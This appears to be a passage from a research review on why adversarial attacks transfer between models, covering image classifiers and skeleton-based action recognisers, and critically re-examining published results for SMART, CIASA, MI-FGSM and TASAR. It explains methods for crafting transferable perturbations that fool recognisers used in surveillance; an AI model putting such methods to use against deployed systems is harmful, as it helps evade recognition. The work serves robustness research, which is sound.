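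Finally, many papers do not report computing cost, although much of the recent progress comes from using more gradients per image.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

The most common explanation for poor transfer is that attacks overfit to the surrogate model. This has some experimental support, since adding momentum to I-FGSM raises its success rate on other models while its success rate on the surrogate stays near 100%.

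Overfitting to the surrogate explains why attacks transfer imperfectly, but not why they transfer at all. Even an attack that didn't overfit would fail to transfer if the surrogate and the target had nothing in common.

### Features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks transfer because different models learn similar "non-robust features" from similar data. These features predict the label well, but a small perturbation can reverse them and so fool many models.

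For a two-class problem with labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is a function $f$ that gives each input a number. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] > 0 \quad \text{(useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] > 0 \quad \text{(robust)}$$

Suppose an attacker can lower $y \cdot f(x)$ by up to 0.5. A feature that averages 0.8 falls to 0.3 and stays useful, but one that averages 0.3 falls to −0.2 and points to the wrong class.

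To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images towards a wrong class and relabelled them with that class. Nearly every label then looked wrong to a person, but networks trained on these images still learned to classify unperturbed ones. This is strong evidence that the perturbations contained features that predict real labels. The link to transfer is less direct, because it also requires the surrogate and the victim to learn the same features.

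People may be able to perceive these features in part. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to each adversarial image and did better than chance on most of them.

DRA's results fit the explanation. DRA fine-tunes ResNet-50 so that the network's gradients follow the data distribution more closely, which should favour features that other models also learn. The attack's mean success rate on the seven undefended victims is 88.2%, and it beats every other attack in the benchmark against both AT and randomised smoothing. But fine-tuning may also change other properties of the surrogate.

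Attacks often transfer better if the attacker stops training the surrogate early. Several researchers have suggested that this is because networks learn robust features first and brittle ones later, but experiments by Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) in *Going Further* count against that explanation. They trained surrogates on altered versions of CIFAR-10 made by Ilyas and colleagues, one containing mostly robust features and another mostly non-robust ones. If the explanation were right, attacks from the surrogate trained on the non-robust version should transfer better as training continues. Instead, transfer from both surrogates peaked between about epochs 50 and 100 and then declined. The best time to stop was also the same whether the victims were trained on robust or non-robust features. These results do not count against the broader idea that attacks transfer because models share features.

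### Gradient alignment and complexity

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, relate transfer to the gradients of the two models. Let $L_v$ be the victim's loss and $L_s$ the surrogate's. If the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length to $\epsilon$, the best single step on the surrogate is $\delta = \epsilon \nabla L_s / \|\nabla L_s\|_2$. Under a linear approximation, this step raises the victim's loss by

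$$L_v(x + \delta) - L_v(x) \approx \delta \cdot \nabla L_v(x) = \epsilon \, \|\nabla L_v(x)\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the victim's gradient determines how vulnerable it is to any attack. The cosine, or gradient alignment, gives the share of the best possible damage that the surrogate achieves.

When an attack limits the change to each pixel, as FGSM does, only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter. Suppose the victim's gradient is (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and the surrogate's is (0.1, −0.4, −0.2). The signs match for the first two values and differ for the third. The transfer attack raises the victim's loss by $(0.5 + 0.3 - 0.2)\epsilon = 0.6\epsilon$, which is 60% of the $1.0\epsilon$ increase from a direct attack.

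On large images, attacks may transfer even when the surrogate's gradient is only weakly aligned with the target's. Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's answer by changing each pixel by about one level, and the usual limit is 16 levels. In the linear approximation, a 16-level perturbation from a surrogate would have the same effect even if it did only one-sixteenth as much damage as the best possible perturbation of that size. The linear approximation is rough over such distances, but this may be why attacks transfer between ImageNet models even though Xiong and colleagues found very low cosine similarity between their gradients.

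Demontis and colleagues tested their analysis on handwritten eights and nines, using several types of classifier, each in a simpler and a more complex version. They trained surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 images. Attacks built on surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the victim's did more of the damage that a direct attack would have done. Within each type, the simpler version had smaller gradients and resisted direct attacks better, but it was also the better surrogate. Simpler surrogates worked about as well with a fifth of the training data. They suggest that complex models have more irregular loss surfaces, which change more when the training data change, so an attack can get stuck at a peak that other models lack.

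They repeated the experiment on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, each represented as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but could not remove any, so that the app would keep working. The main findings held, which suggests that gradient alignment matters outside images too. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, behaved differently. On the digits, small changes to nearly every pixel fooled them easily, because some trees split on tiny differences in a single pixel. They resisted much better on the apps, where the attacker could change only a few features and so could not affect every tree.

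The advice to use simple surrogates does not always hold for deep networks. Demontis and colleagues simplified their small neural networks with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and recommended strong regularisation. Gubri and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 surrogate worked best with the same weight decay used to train the victims, and that stronger weight decay made it worse.

Alignment also does not explain why the gradients of two models point in similar directions. Shared features are a plausible reason, so the two explanations are compatible.

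### Flat weights

Flatness can refer to the loss surface over the surrogate's weights, with the image fixed, or over the image, with the weights fixed. The two are easy to confuse. Niu and colleagues, for example, define flat maxima in terms of small changes to the model's parameters but cite RAP and PGN, which search for flatness around the image.

The evidence that flatness in the weights helps transfer comes mainly from Gubri and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 50 and 100. Sharpness in the weights dropped abruptly after each cut, and transfer peaked at the same time. Transfer then declined as sharpness slowly rose again. When they moved the cut to another epoch, the peak moved with it, and with a constant learning rate there was no peak. These results show only a correlation between flatness and transfer, since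 the learning rate affects more than sharpness.

They then intervened more directly with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights surrounded by low loss. At each step, SAM moves the weights $w$ a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

$$e = \rho \, \frac{\nabla_w L(w)}{\|\nabla_w L(w)\|_2}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \alpha \nabla_w L(w + e)$$

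This leaves out weight decay. SAM's original setting is $\rho = 0.05$, but 0.3 gave the best surrogates. These are the success rates on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 4/255, averaged over ten victims:

| Attack | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate trained with SAM ($\rho = 0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 26.8% | 59.6% |
| RAP | 26.2% | 56.2% |
| DIM | 47.0% | 72.5% |
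| LGV | 53.5% | 54.7% |

SAM adds 25 to 33 points to the first four attacks. LGV gains almost nothing, perhaps because collecting several versions of the surrogate during extra training already provides much of the same benefit.

With the smaller ResNet-18, the larger $\rho$ improved transfer even though it reduced ImageNet accuracy to 67.9%, compared with 69.8% for ordinary training, so a more accurate surrogate does not explain the improvement. Together with the failure of weight decay, this suggests that SAM does something more specific than making the network simpler or better at its task.

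It is still not certain that flatness is the cause. SAM may change the features a network learns as well as its sharpness, and Gubri and colleagues leave such side effects to future research. Slight adversarial training, which trains the surrogate on tiny perturbations, reaches 49.7% in the I-FGSM test, about the same as SAM. Its inventors credit it with removing non-robust features, but adversarial training also makes the weights flatter, so either effect could explain the result.

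### Flat inputs and "deceptive flatness"

The evidence for flatness around the image is weaker. Ge and colleagues, who developed PGN, acknowledge that the link between flatness and transfer lacks a theoretical explanation. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), the MEF paper, acknowledges this too.

Experiments have not isolated the effect of flatness on transfer either. Attacks designed to find flat regions also average gradients over nearby images, and that averaging alone accounts for most of PGN's gain over MI-FGSM. GGS has no flatness term, yet it transfers better than PGN.

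Zhang and colleagues designed AFA to avoid "deceptive flatness", a small flat patch surrounded by steep slopes. It combines two measures over a neighbourhood $B$ of radius $\xi$ around the adversarial example. Written for a loss that the attacker wants to keep high, these are

$$\Psi_0 = \max_{x' \in B}\left[L(x) - L(x')\right], \qquad \Psi_1 = \xi \cdot \max_{x' \in B} \|\nabla L(x')\|_2$$

RAP tries to reduce the largest drop in loss nearby, and PGN tries to reduce a measure based on the steepest slope. Zhang and colleagues suggest that PGN can treat a small flat area as if it were a broad one.

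If both measures are computed exactly, however, the second already covers the first. The loss cannot drop by more than the distance travelled times the steepest slope along the way, so $\Psi_0$ cannot exceed $\Psi_1$ if $\xi$ is the largest Euclidean distance within the neighbourhood. Suppose the loss is constant for one unit around the image and then falls by 5 per unit. With a radius of 3, $\Psi_0$ is 10 and $\Psi_1$ is 15, so both detect the slope. With a radius of 1, both are zero. Deceptive flatness must therefore come from too small a radius or from an attack that checks too few points. Using both measures together does not necessarily fix either of these problems with the search.

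In AFA's ablation, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the mean success rate on six victim models was 58.5% for momentum with plain averaging over neighbours, 67.5% with the flatness objective added, and 69.0% after a further change to the sampling. But AFA gives its flatness term almost no weight, and it in effect sums four gradients per neighbour, where plain averaging computes one. The nine-point gain probably comes from the extra gradients, so the ablation does not settle whether flatness improves transfer.

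Zhang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the victim's loss near the example. The bound is the surrogate's loss, minus the flatness measure, minus the largest difference between the two models' losses in that neighbourhood. If the surrogate's loss is 10 on a perfectly flat plateau but the two models' losses can differ by 8, the victim's loss is only guaranteed to be at least 2. Flatness therefore cannot guarantee transfer between models that are too different. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a similar bound, based on flatness and the difference between models, and its attack addresses both by extending RAP to a diverse set of surrogates.

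### What the explanations predict for other data

Each explanation has consequences that researchers can test on data other than images:

| Explanation | Prediction for other data | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the surrogate | Attacks fool the surrogate but not the victim. Momentum, averaging and ensembles narrow the gap. | These remedies do not help, even though the models share weaknesses. |
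| Shared non-robust features | Attacks transfer when models learn the same brittle features and the attacker is allowed to change them. | Models that rely on different features still fall for the same examples. |
| Gradient alignment | Attacks transfer best between models whose gradients agree, especially to victims with large gradients. | Well-aligned surrogates transfer no better than poorly aligned ones. |
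| Flat weights | Training the surrogate with SAM, or averaging over several sets of weights, improves an otherwise unchanged attack. | The surrogate's weights become flatter but transfer does not improve. |
| Flat inputs | Examples in flatter regions transfer better, even when every attack uses the same number of gradients. | Plain averaging over neighbours works just as well. |

A low success rate alone is not enough to identify the cause of poor transfer, because a new kind of data usually changes the features, the gradients and the loss surface together. To test whether sharp loss surfaces cause poor transfer between skeleton models, for example, researchers would need to flatten the surrogate's loss surface while keeping the data, victims and attack the same. They would also need to check how often the attack fools the surrogate itself, because frequent failures there would mean that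 the problem starts before transfer.

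## Skeletal motion: the reported failure and its evidence

A skeleton-based action recogniser classifies a person's actions, such as drinking or kicking, from the positions of their joints over time. Depth cameras and motion-capture systems record these positions, and software can estimate them from ordinary video. Joint positions leave out lighting, clothing and background, which makes them attractive for surveillance and sports analysis.

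Several researchers report that attacks transfer poorly between skeleton recognisers. *TASAR* (Diao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that gradient, input-transformation and ensemble methods all "struggle in skeletal data". The evidence supports the narrower claim that techniques which improve the basic attack, I-FGSM, on images help much less on skeletons. I-FGSM itself transfers about as badly between skeleton recognisers as between image classifiers.

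### Skeletons and the models that classify them

In most of the tests below, a motion has 60 frames with three coordinates for each of 25 joints, or 4,500 values per person. A 224 by 224 colour image has about 33 times as many, so small changes to a motion have fewer values over which to add up. The values also depend on one another, because bones keep their length and joints move smoothly from frame to frame.

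Researchers mostly use three datasets. NTU60 has 56,880 clips of 60 actions by 40 people, recorded with a Kinect depth camera. NTU120 extends it to 114,480 clips, 120 actions and 106 people. HDM05 has only 2,337 motion-capture sequences of 130 actions by five people, but its skeletons jitter less.

ST-GCN was the first recogniser to apply graph convolution to skeletons. It treats the joints as nodes of a graph and the bones as links. Each layer computes new features $h'_i$ for joint $i$ from the features $h_j$ of the joints in its neighbourhood $N(i)$:

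$$h'_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{W_{t(i,j)}\, h_j}{n_{ij}}$$

Here $W$ holds the learned weights, $t(i,j)$ is the type of neighbour, and $n_{ij}$ is a count that keeps the sum from growing with the number of neighbours. At the elbow, for example, the layer combines features of the shoulder, elbow and wrist. ST-GCN also links each joint to itself in nearby frames, so it can follow movement.

Later recognisers change the graph or replace it:

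| Recogniser | Main difference from ST-GCN |
|---|---|
| 2s-AGCN | Learns which joints to link, and combines one network for joint positions with another for bones. The joint network alone is called js-AGCN. |
| MS-G3D | Links distant joints directly, and uses both joints and bones. |
| CTR-GCN | Learns one shared graph and adjusts it for each feature channel. |
| FR-HEAD | Refines a graph network's features so that it separates easily confused actions better. |
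| STTFormer, SkateFormer | Transformers, which use attention to relate joints across frames. |

### Two attacks made for skeletons

Both of the main skeleton-specific attacks, SMART and CIASA, are white-box attacks. Researchers test their transferability by giving the finished examples to other recognisers.

Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, designed SMART to keep the altered motion looking natural. For an original motion $q$ and an altered motion $\hat{q}$, SMART minimises

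$$0.4\,L_c + 0.6\left(0.3\, l_{dyn} + 0.7\, l_{bone}\right), \qquad l_{dyn} = 0.6\,\|q - \hat{q}\|_2^2 + 0.4\,\|\ddot{q} - \ddot{\hat{q}}\|_2^2$$

The term $L_c$ falls as the recogniser becomes more wrong, $l_{bone}$ penalises changes in bone length, and $l_{dyn}$ penalises changes in the joints' positions and accelerations.

Acceleration matters because two perturbations that are equally large under an ordinary perturbation budget can look very different. If the attack moves a wrist 1 cm to the right in every frame, the wrist's acceleration does not change. If it moves the wrist 1 cm right, 1 cm left and 1 cm right in successive frames, the acceleration at the middle frame changes by 1 + 1 − 2 × (−1) = 4 cm per frame squared, and the arm visibly shakes.

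SMART's original version relies on these penalties instead of a fixed budget. On NTU60 it fooled each of five recognisers at least 92.5% of the time. In a side-by-side test with HDM05 and another dataset, participants missed the alteration in about 82% of cases.

*Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Liu, Akhtar and Mian, 2019) presents CIASA, a targeted attack with a fixed budget. After each step, CIASA clips the joint positions to the budget, then restores every bone to its original length, working outwards from the root of the skeleton. Its loss also penalises high acceleration and poses that a second network classifies as artificial. With a budget of 0.01, it made ST-GCN predict its least likely label for about 99% of NTU60 motions.

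Even with these safeguards, the alterations may be noticeable. In *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that existing attacks still add noise-like movement, and that researchers overlooked it partly because the datasets are themselves noisy.

### Where the claim comes from

In the sentence about all three families, Diao and colleagues list nine attacks, including MI-FGSM, PGN, DIM, BSR, L2T and SVRE. The only evidence they cite is *Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which tests only one of the nine, MI-FGSM. Its main experiments and supplement include no input-transformation or ensemble attacks.

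Their main subject was an attack that needs no labels, no training data and no access to the victim. They ran transfer attacks as a side experiment, to test a gradient that takes the motion's dynamics into account. For this they used SMART with different update rules, on NTU60 with a budget of 0.01:

| Surrogate | Victim | I-FGSM inside SMART | MI-FGSM inside SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s-AGCN | ST-GCN | 2.10% | 2.10% |
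| 2s-AGCN | MS-G3D | 2.58% | 2.59% |
| ST-GCN | 2s-AGCN | 2.20% | 2.34% |
| ST-GCN | MS-G3D | 2.00% | 2.10% |
| MS-G3D | ST-GCN | 1.71% | 1.69% |
| MS-G3D | 2s-AGCN | 1.76% | 1.79% |

These are fooling rates, the share of motions whose predicted label changes. Lu and colleagues conclude that MI-FGSM performs poorly on skeletons and point out that its rate "declines to 1.69%" in the fifth row, a drop of 0.02 percentage points.

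The supplement suggests a simpler reason why all the rates are so low, namely that SMART stops as soon as it fools the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate and the victim both start with a margin of 3 in favour of the correct action, and each step lowers the surrogate's margin by 1 and the victim's by 0.5. After four steps the surrogate's margin is −1 and SMART stops, but the victim's margin is still 1. The transfer attack therefore fails, although three more steps would have fooled the victim too.

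Lu and colleagues' measurements of visible distortion, which add up the average changes in joint position, bone length and acceleration, fit this explanation. Examples made with I-FGSM inside SMART score between 1.1 and 2.4, depending on the surrogate. Their label-free attack, using I-FGSM with the same budget for a full 400 iterations, scores 95.9. It also fools victims more often, although it uses less information, with success rates of 13.9% for 2s-AGCN, 9.6% for ST-GCN and 10.6% for MS-G3D. Momentum raises its success rate on all six victims tested, by 2.7 points on average.

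Another experiment in the same paper gives much higher transfer rates for SMART itself. As a baseline for the label-free attack, Lu and colleagues built SMART examples on js-AGCN and tested them on four other recognisers. These are the fooling rates at the largest budget for each dataset:

| Victim | NTU60 | NTU120 | HDM05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 12.9% | 23.8% | 24.3% |
| MS-G3D | 35.2% | 24.6% | 87.0% |
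| SGN | 26.0% | 37.9% | 4.0% |
| AS-GCN | 20.9% | 24.2% | 27.6% |

On NTU60, with a budget of 0.01, SMART fools MS-G3D 35.2% of the time when the examples are crafted on js-AGCN, but only 2.6% when they are crafted on 2s-AGCN, which contains the same kind of joint network. Lu and colleagues report running all attacks in the baseline comparison for 400 iterations, so they probably turned early stopping off. The surrogates also differ, since 2s-AGCN adds a network for bones, and no experiment separates the effect of the surrogate from that of early stopping. In either case, rates of about 2% cannot show that image methods fail on skeletons.

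### Earlier tests with high transfer rates

Lu and colleagues in turn cite the SMART paper for the view that transfer attacks do badly on skeletons. Its results are more mixed. Wang, He and colleagues tested eight pairs of recognisers on NTU60, counting only motions that the recognisers had classified correctly:

| Surrogate | Victim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2s-AGCN | DGNN | 98.4% |
| 2s-AGCN | AS-GCN | 98.1% |
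| 2s-AGCN | SGN | 97.8% |
| 2s-AGCN | MS-G3D | 3.1% |
| DGNN | 2s-AGCN | 90.6% |
| DGNN | AS-GCN | 7.2% |
| AS-GCN | 2s-AGCN | 91.2% |
| AS-GCN | DGNN | 10.9% |

Five of the eight pairs exceed 90%, and the other three are at or below 11%. Wang, He and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that 2s-AGCN's decision boundaries overlap with those of both DGNN and AS-GCN, whose boundaries overlap little with each other. This version of SMART has no fixed budget, so its perturbations may also have been larger than those in later tests.

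CIASA's first transfer test also succeeded. Liu, Akhtar and Mian built examples on ST-GCN with a budget of 0.012, and these fooled 2s-AGCN 88.4% of the time. Diao and colleagues later measured a 3.4% success rate for the same attack and pair of recognisers, with a budget of 0.01.

A budget one-sixth smaller is unlikely to explain such a gap by itself, but the two budgets may be in different units. Liu, Akhtar and Mian report that 0.02 on their scale equals one-twentieth of the average skeleton's height, so their budget of 0.012 would be about 5 cm for a person 1.7 metres tall. Diao and colleagues do not state their unit, but if it is metres, their budget of 0.01 would be only 1 cm. They also converted all motions to a common format, which may have changed both the recognisers and the attack.

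*Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020) reports a milder difficulty. Its transfer test used HCN, a different recogniser, as the surrogate, with another HCN model and 2s-AGCN as victims. Even with larger perturbations than usual, transferability was "a little limited compared with adversarial images".

### The RobustBenchHAR results

Diao and colleagues' own experiments provide better evidence. Their benchmark, RobustBenchHAR, has seven recognisers, ten attacks, three datasets and two defences. Each attack runs for 200 iterations with a budget of 0.01. The table gives average untargeted success rates (%) on the victims. The first four columns show the surrogates for NTU60, and the last two average over those surrogates.

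| Attack | ST-GCN | MS-G3D | CTR-GCN | STTFormer | NTU60 mean | NTU120 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 13.2 | 22.0 | 24.7 | 15.7 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 19.7 | 16.7 | 31.3 | 15.4 | 20.8 | 22.5 |
| DIM | 21.7 | 29.3 | 21.2 | 24.7 | 24.2 | 22.2 |
| MIG | 27.9 | 31.0 | 37.4 | 19.9 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| SMART | 6.4 | 13.8 | 9.9 | 11.0 | 10.3 | 14.0 |
| CIASA | 6.5 | 11.6 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 12.2 |

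MIG has the highest mean of these attacks on both datasets. The attack Diao and colleagues introduce in the same paper transfers even better.

Diao and colleagues do not say whether they excluded samples that the victim models misclassified without an attack, so some of the reported successes may be ordinary errors. This matters most for ST-GCN. In the NTU60 test, even the weakest attack on it has a success rate of 14.7%, compared with 2.2% for the weakest attack on MS-G3D.

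The averages also depend on which recognisers are the victims. CTR-GCN has the highest average of the surrogates for I-FGSM, at 24.7%, but this includes 45.0% on FR-HEAD. On its other four victims it averages 19.6%, less than MS-G3D's average.

All four image methods have higher means than the two skeleton-specific attacks on both datasets. This is partly because SMART and CIASA have to preserve bone lengths and smooth movement, while the image methods may move every joint to the edge of the budget in any direction. CIASA was also designed to make the model predict a chosen label. The comparison does not measure how noticeable the altered motions are, so it does not show which attack would work best against a system that a person also watches.

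The size of the image methods' lead is uncertain for another reason. Diao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Skeleton-based Action Recognition*, an earlier preprint by much the same group, describe the same budget and number of iterations but report much lower rates for the image methods. These are NTU60 averages over the four victims that both versions include:

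| Attack | ST-GCN surrogate, 2024 | ST-GCN surrogate, 2025 | MS-G3D surrogate, 2024 | MS-G3D surrogate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 5.1% | 12.7% | 10.1% | 23.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 5.9% | 21.6% | 13.0% | 17.8% |
| SMART | 5.5% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 14.2% |

MI-FGSM's transfer rate from ST-GCN to MS-G3D rose from 2.7% to 27.2% between the two versions. SMART's rates are identical to two decimal places for every victim in both versions, so the group apparently reran the image methods and reused the old SMART results. In the 2024 version, SMART and MI-FGSM had similar rates. If the group changed a setting after that, SMART might also improve under the new setting. CIASA does not appear in the 2024 results, so this doubt does not apply to it.

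The targeted results changed in the opposite direction. On NTU60, MI-FGSM's average targeted success ranged from 3.8% to 7.6% across surrogates in 2024 and from 1.7% to 3.4% in 2025. Choosing one of 60 labels at random would match the target 1.7% of the time. On three of the four surrogates in the 2025 test, MI-FGSM reached the chosen label less than a third of the time on the surrogate itself, so most of these attacks had already failed before transfer.

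Defences have uneven effects. With ST-GCN as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fools an undefended MS-G3D 27.2% of the time on NTU60. Adversarial training with TRADES reduces this to 5.5%, in line with its strong effect on image attacks. BEAT, which adds a small Bayesian component to an already trained recogniser, gives no protection in this case, with a rate of 30.4%.

### Ensembles of recognisers

Diao and colleagues' 2025 paper shows its ensemble results only in a chart, but the 2024 preprint lists them. The group attacked ST-GCN, MS-G3D and DGNN together, using either plain averaging (ENS) or SVRE. The preprint also includes MBA, the Bayesian attack on images by Li and colleagues, with MS-G3D as its only base network. These are average success rates on 2s-AGCN, CTR-GCN and FR-HEAD, which none of the attacks used as surrogates:

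| Attack | Surrogates | HDM05 | NTU60 | NTU120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | MS-G3D | 3.2% | 10.6% | 15.5% |
| ENS | Three recognisers | 4.2% | 16.0% | 13.8% |
| SVRE | Three recognisers | 5.5% | 19.9% | 15.6% |
| MBA | Bayesian version of MS-G3D | 33.1% | 38.3% | 37.6% |

Compared with MI-FGSM on MS-G3D alone, SVRE gains about nine points on NTU60, two on HDM05 and almost nothing on NTU120. Plain averaging loses slightly on NTU120. On images, by contrast, averaging over four networks more than doubled MI-FGSM's success on vision transformers.

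The ensemble attacks often fail on their own surrogates. On NTU60, ENS fools ST-GCN 54.5% of the time and MS-G3D 50.6%, while SVRE reaches 65.4% and 48.6%. MI-FGSM on a single surrogate fooled the same two recognisers 97.9% and 90.2% of the time, so poor transfer cannot be the only problem. The recognisers' gradients may conflict, or one recogniser may produce much larger scores than the others and dominate the average. Success rates on the third surrogate, DGNN, would help to distinguish these explanations, but the preprint does not report them.

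MBA's results contradict the claim that all three families perform poorly. MBA is one of the nine attacks Diao and colleagues cover in that claim, but in their own test it succeeds on more than a third of the motions in NTU60 and NTU120. The MI-FGSM figures in the table come from the 2024 runs, so MBA's lead over MI-FGSM might be smaller under the later settings.

### How skeletons compare with images

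The image benchmark tested four of the same attacks, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate against seven undefended victim models. The last two columns give each attack's gain over I-FGSM in percentage points.

| Attack | Images | Skeletons, NTU60 | Gain on images | Gain on NTU60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 19.6% | 18.9% | – | – |
| MI-FGSM | 34.3% | 20.8% | 14.7 | 1.9 |
| MIG | 48.4% | 29.1% | 28.8 | 10.2 |
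| DIM | 50.9% | 24.2% | 31.3 | 5.3 |

I-FGSM's success rates on images and skeletons are almost equal, but this comparison is rough because the image attacks ran for 10 steps with a budget of 16/255, whereas the skeleton attacks ran for 200 steps with a budget of 0.01 in different units. A larger budget on skeletons would raise all four rates. The gains over I-FGSM are more informative, because all the attacks within each test had the same budget. On skeletons, the gains are about a third as large as on images for MIG, a sixth for DIM and an eighth for MI-FGSM. The number of steps could still affect them, since the benefit of momentum may change over a long attack.

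Momentum's effect on the success rate depends on the surrogate. On NTU60, it raises the rate by more than six points with ST-GCN or CTR-GCN, barely changes it with STTFormer, and lowers it by five points with MS-G3D. It also lowers the rate with MS-G3D on NTU120. On images, momentum raised success on all seven undefended victims, though the benchmark used only one surrogate. MIG is more consistent than MI-FGSM and beats I-FGSM with every surrogate on both skeleton datasets.

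DIM's results suggest that its transformation suits some recognisers better than others. On NTU60, it fools its own surrogate only 78.0% of the time when the surrogate is ST-GCN and 53.2% when it is CTR-GCN, while MI-FGSM fools both at least 99% of the time. On images, DIM almost always fooled its surrogate. A skeleton has no natural grid for DIM to resize. If an attacker makes one out of joints and frames, resizing blends joints that are next to each other in the list, even if they are on different limbs. Diao and colleagues do not describe how they adapted the method.

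With MS-G3D as the surrogate, however, DIM fools the surrogate every time and transfers 12.6 points better than MI-FGSM, close to its 16.6-point advantage on images. With STTFormer, its advantage is more than nine points. The transformation can therefore work on skeletons, at least with some surrogates. Testing the recognisers on transformed clean motions would show whether ST-GCN and CTR-GCN misclassify DIM's altered inputs even without an attack.

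## Skeletal motion: the sharp-loss explanation and the TASAR attack

Diao and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of attacks between skeleton recognisers to sharp loss surfaces, and built TASAR to smooth the surrogate's loss surface. On NTU60, TASAR transfers about twice as well as I-FGSM, but their experiments cast doubt on whether smoothing is the reason.

### The argument and its evidence

The argument is that adversarial examples built on a surrogate with a sharp loss surface transfer badly, and that skeleton recognisers have sharper loss surfaces than image classifiers. Smoothing the surrogate should therefore improve transfer between skeleton recognisers.

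Diao and colleagues cite earlier work on images, including the paper that introduced RAP, to support the claim that sharp surrogates transfer badly. But RAP looks for regions where the loss is flat around the image, whereas Diao and colleagues plot the loss over the weights. Experiments by Gubri and colleagues support the claim better because they used SAM to flatten the loss of image surrogates over the weights.

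The claim that skeleton recognisers have sharper loss surfaces than image classifiers is based on plots. Diao and colleagues moved each network's weights along two random directions and plotted the loss as height. The surfaces for ST-GCN and CTR-GCN, trained on NTU60, were much steeper than the surface for ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

These networks differ in their number of classes as well as their kind of data, with 10 classes for CIFAR-10 and 60 for NTU60. A network that assigns every class the same probability therefore has a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and log 60 ≈ 4.1 on NTU60, so moving the weights far enough to reduce both networks to such guessing would raise the loss more on NTU60. The size of the weights also affects the comparison, because a random step of fixed length disturbs small weights more than large ones. Scaling the step to the weights corrects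 for this, but Diao and colleagues do not say whether they did so.

They also compare skeleton recognisers. On NTU60, CTR-GCN has a flatter loss surface than ST-GCN and is the better surrogate. STTFormer resembles ST-GCN on NTU60, but on NTU120 it is flatter and transfers better. The link between flatness and transferability is a correlation across a handful of surfaces, judged by eye. They consider MS-G3D the best surrogate, but attribute this to its use of bones as well as joints.

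The results for I-FGSM fit the sharp-loss explanation poorly. If sharp loss surfaces were the main obstacle to transfer on skeletons, they should also limit I-FGSM, but it transfers about as well on skeletons as it does between image classifiers.

### Small layers on a frozen recogniser

TASAR smooths the surrogate by making it Bayesian. The Bayesian attack by Li and colleagues does this by sampling complete networks, which is resource-intensive. For MS-G3D, the resulting surrogate has 255.57 million weights, 20 times the original network's 12.78 million.

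TASAR instead freezes the trained recogniser $f_\theta$ and adds a small network $g_{\theta'}$ with two layers, which adjusts the recogniser's logits:

$$\text{logits} = f_\theta(x) + g_{\theta'}\left(f_\theta(x)\right)$$

Training changes only the added weights $\theta'$. Diao and colleagues sample three of these added networks from an approximate posterior, then make 20 copies of each with random noise on the weights. Each attack step sums the gradients from all 60 copies. For MS-G3D, the added networks contain only about 12,000 weights. For ST-GCN, training them took 0.65 hours, compared with 5.7 hours for sampling complete networks.

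The design also limits what the added layers can do. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the motion is

$$\nabla_x L = J(x)^{\top} v$$

where $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the frozen recogniser's logits and $v$ has one number per class. An ordinary attack on the same recogniser has the same $J(x)$ at the same motion. The added layers change only $v$, which sets how hard the attack pushes each class's score up or down. They cannot smooth the part of the network that turns joint positions into scores.

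### The smoothing step

To find added networks in a flat region, TASAR trains them against the worst nearby shift $\Delta$ in their weights:

$$\min_{\theta'_k}\; \max_{\Delta}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\left(x, y, \theta, \theta'_k + \Delta\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of added networks, and a Gaussian distribution limits how large the shift can be. Under a linear approximation, the worst shift follows the gradient, as in SAM:

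$$\Delta^* = \lambda\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta'} L}{\|\nabla_{\theta'} L\|}$$

Allowing for this shift adds a term with the Hessian to the training gradient. Diao and colleagues approximate that term by comparing two gradients:

$$\nabla L(\theta') + \frac{1}{\gamma}\left[\nabla L(\theta' + \gamma \Delta^*) - \nabla L(\theta')\right], \qquad \gamma = \frac{0.1}{\|\Delta^*\|}$$

Their default is $\lambda = 0.001$, so $\Delta^*$ has a length of 0.001 and $\gamma$ is 100. The formula then reduces to

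$$0.99\, \nabla L(\theta') + 0.01\, \nabla L(\theta' + \gamma\Delta^*)$$

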